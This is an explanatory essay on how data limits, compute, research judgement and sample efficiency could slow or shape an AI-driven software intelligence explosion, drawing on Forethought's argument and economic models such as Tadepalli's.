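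Even unreliable agents can save a lot of human work if someone can spot their failures. Suppose building a banking task takes 57 hours and consists of ten parts of equal length, and an agent succeeds at each part 35 percent of the time. That is OpenAI's success rate for research tasks of about this length, so it is only illustrative for banking. The agent has about a 1 in 36,000 chance of getting all ten parts right on the first try. But if an expert checks each attempt and the agent retries the parts it got wrong, it needs about 29 attempts in total on average. At half an hour per check, the expert's work falls from 57 hours to about 14.

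If a program could do the checking, the rest of the work would mostly take compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher each day. That works out to about $50 per hour of agent time, though the estimate is rough because it divides a median by an average. This isn't negligible next to an expert's wage, but an agent may do several hours of human work in an hour, and a developer can run thousands of agents without recruiting anyone.

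### When experts have nothing more to teach

AI companies currently improve their data largely by extracting what people already know from web pages, experts and existing software. Forethought argues that this will get harder once AI research systems are as good as the best human researchers.

Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers could easily get from experts or from things people have made. To improve data beyond that level, AI has to create something better than any example it has seen. One method is to let a model think about a problem for a long time, then train the next model to produce the improved answer quickly. Developers can then repeat the process with the new model. This takes a lot of compute, and it works only if longer thinking produces better answers.

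With reinforcement learning, training data can pass the human ceiling, as AlphaZero's games did. Forethought also notes that data in many areas has already been approaching that ceiling. It considers it plausible that AI progress in those areas hasn't slowed, in which case the ceiling may have little effect.

New research techniques also lack training data. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of papers, tutorials, forum answers and programs. If AI invents a replacement, no such body of writing will exist, and one AI-written paper won't be enough for models that need many examples to learn an idea. AI might therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on the techniques it has just invented, a problem Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Developers could address this by having AI write a large and varied set of examples, or by finding training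 methods that need fewer.

These problems matter most during what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI software while the supply of chips grows slowly. It would begin roughly when a company's AI could make as much research progress alone as its researchers could without modern AI. Forethought expects the data problems to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they made the explosion take more than twice as long.

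A shortage of text matters less in this argument, because researchers can use the same dataset in every experiment. Forethought takes a shortage of compute more seriously. It thinks the lack of compute could plausibly prevent the explosion if algorithms improve only half as fast when training runs stop growing.

### Is the handicap the same at every stage?

Forethought gives two reasons for expecting acceleration to continue. In its summary, it argues that data problems make every step harder by about the same amount, so if each step would have taken less time than the last, it still will. In its more detailed discussion, it instead describes one-time slowdowns that end when better learning methods solve the problem. Progress would accelerate in either case, but the total delay would be quite different.

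In the following illustration, the first round of improvement would take 12 months and each later round would take three quarters as long as the one before if there were no data problems. In the last two columns, data problems make the first round take 1.5 times as long, and that multiple grows with each round, by 20 percent in one column and 50 percent in the other.

| Round | No handicap | Paid once | 50% longer each time | Handicap grows 20% a round | Handicap grows 50% a round |
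|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 13.5 | 16.2 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 14.6 | 22.8 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 11.8 | 28.8 |

In this example, progress keeps accelerating even if the handicap grows, as long as it grows by less than a third each round. But if each round would be only 5 percent shorter than the last without the handicap, a handicap growing by a little over 5 percent each round would stop the acceleration.

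The handicap may grow at first. The first new technique would probably resemble existing ones, so most human writing about AI would still be useful, but by the fifth, much of it might be obsolete. The handicap should stop growing once little of that writing is still relevant, and AI may meanwhile get better at producing its own teaching material. Forethought's conclusion is therefore more convincing for the long run than for the early rounds, when progress might stop accelerating for a while.

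### People or compute?

A paper by Karthik Tadepalli, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, offers a way to estimate when AI labour could replace human labour. It treats research as a large set of tasks, of which AI can do a certain share. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, so they do those faster, but they still limit the total. With unlimited AI labour, the most that research can speed up is

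(1 − share AI can do)^(−1/(1 − elasticity))

The elasticity here is between research tasks. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which gives these limits:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 5.9 times |
| 75% | 35 times |
| 90% | 370 times |

The 26 percent is Anthropic's figure for work that Claude leads. It is high for this formula, which assumes that AI does its share without people, because people still supervised Claude. Human labour would be a tight limit at 26 percent automation but a very loose one at 90 percent.

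AI also has to become more efficient, producing more research from the same compute, as well as doing more kinds of task. If the number of chips stays fixed, spreading AI labour across more tasks leaves less for each. Tadepalli shows that acceleration sustains itself only if both kinds of improvement are fast enough. The speed of each is measured by its returns, the number of times it doubles when total past research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if both returns are above one.

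From recent data, he estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (the range of tasks AI can do) and 1.07 for efficiency. The ranges are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. The acceleration happened in 49 percent of his simulations, and efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent. The acceleration never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

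If these estimates are right, the compute needed to run AI researchers is more likely to hold back progress than the tasks only people can do. But Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of software and research tasks AI can complete, which may overstate progress on less clearly defined work. His model also leaves out the compute for training and experiments.

The efficiency estimate is so close to one that a data shortage could change the result. Suppose a tenth of the past efficiency gains came from improvements in data that developers couldn't continue. The returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.96, and each doubling of efficiency would take about 3 percent longer than the one before, instead of 4 percent less time. This is a problem for Forethought's argument because permanently losing one source of improvement may prevent acceleration, even though an equal delay in every round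 would not.

Another calibration, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, finds that AI isn't yet raising research productivity enough for progress to accelerate without more people or compute. The paper estimates that this would take a gain of at least 15 percent for each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, and that the gain has been about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents. The paper suggests that the effect is getting stronger, so it doesn't rule out AI reaching the threshold soon.

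### Can AI learn research judgement?

Choosing what to work on is the work that people still do most. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote, and people decided which ideas to pursue. According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, they credited those ideas to people.

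Good judgement is difficult to train because grading it is slow and takes a lot of compute. A program can check a proof in minutes, but finding out whether a research idea works may take a large experiment. Suppose testing one idea takes 10^22 FLOP, and a model proposes 64 ideas for each of 1,000 research problems. Testing all of them would take 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Grok 4's training run. Even then, the tests would miss ideas that fail at first and become important later.

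AI has progressed fastest on tasks where answers are easy to check. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show a recent acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check. If that pattern lasts, AI would automate the measurable parts of research, and people would still have to do the parts that matter most for its direction.

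AI seems to be improving at those parts too. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. Choosing the next step is much narrower than choosing a research programme, but a lot of research consists of choosing next steps. OpenAI's researchers had credited the ideas behind an earlier model to people, but they said that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key pretraining insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

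People may still need to check AI's work after AI has taken over the planning. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of AI-produced mathematical results. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Mathematics is one of the easier fields to check, and a computer can verify a formal proof completely. A mistaken conclusion about which dataset is best could go unnoticed for longer. Agents that produce more results also give people more to review.

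### Learning new jobs from little data

Even if AI could do all AI research, it might still need people to teach it other jobs. Current models usually need far more examples than a person to learn something new, and most jobs have left few records to learn from. If models continued to need so many examples, developers would have to keep buying tasks and demonstrations for each kind of work.

Forethought expects automated researchers to find learning methods that need much less data. To the objection that skills transfer poorly between tasks, it replies that a learning method can transfer even when a trained model doesn't. AlphaZero's method could master both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Automated researchers could therefore develop a better method on computer-based tasks, check it on very different ones, and then apply it to ordinary jobs. Human learning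 shows that such efficiency is possible. But Forethought says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far, so it relies partly on other routes, such as letting models learn while they work.

If AI had human-level sample efficiency, fairly little human work would remain. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, providing over 300 years of experience per job. Covering 1,000 jobs would take a million people, but they would do their normal work while recording. Jobs that only one person does would take longer, because AI would have to learn by following that person.

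Companies might refuse to share the recordings. Forethought thinks many would agree if the AI trained on their data worked only for them, and that competition would push the rest to agree too. It guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion. Exclusive deals would slow learning, since each AI would learn from one company's data instead of a whole industry's.
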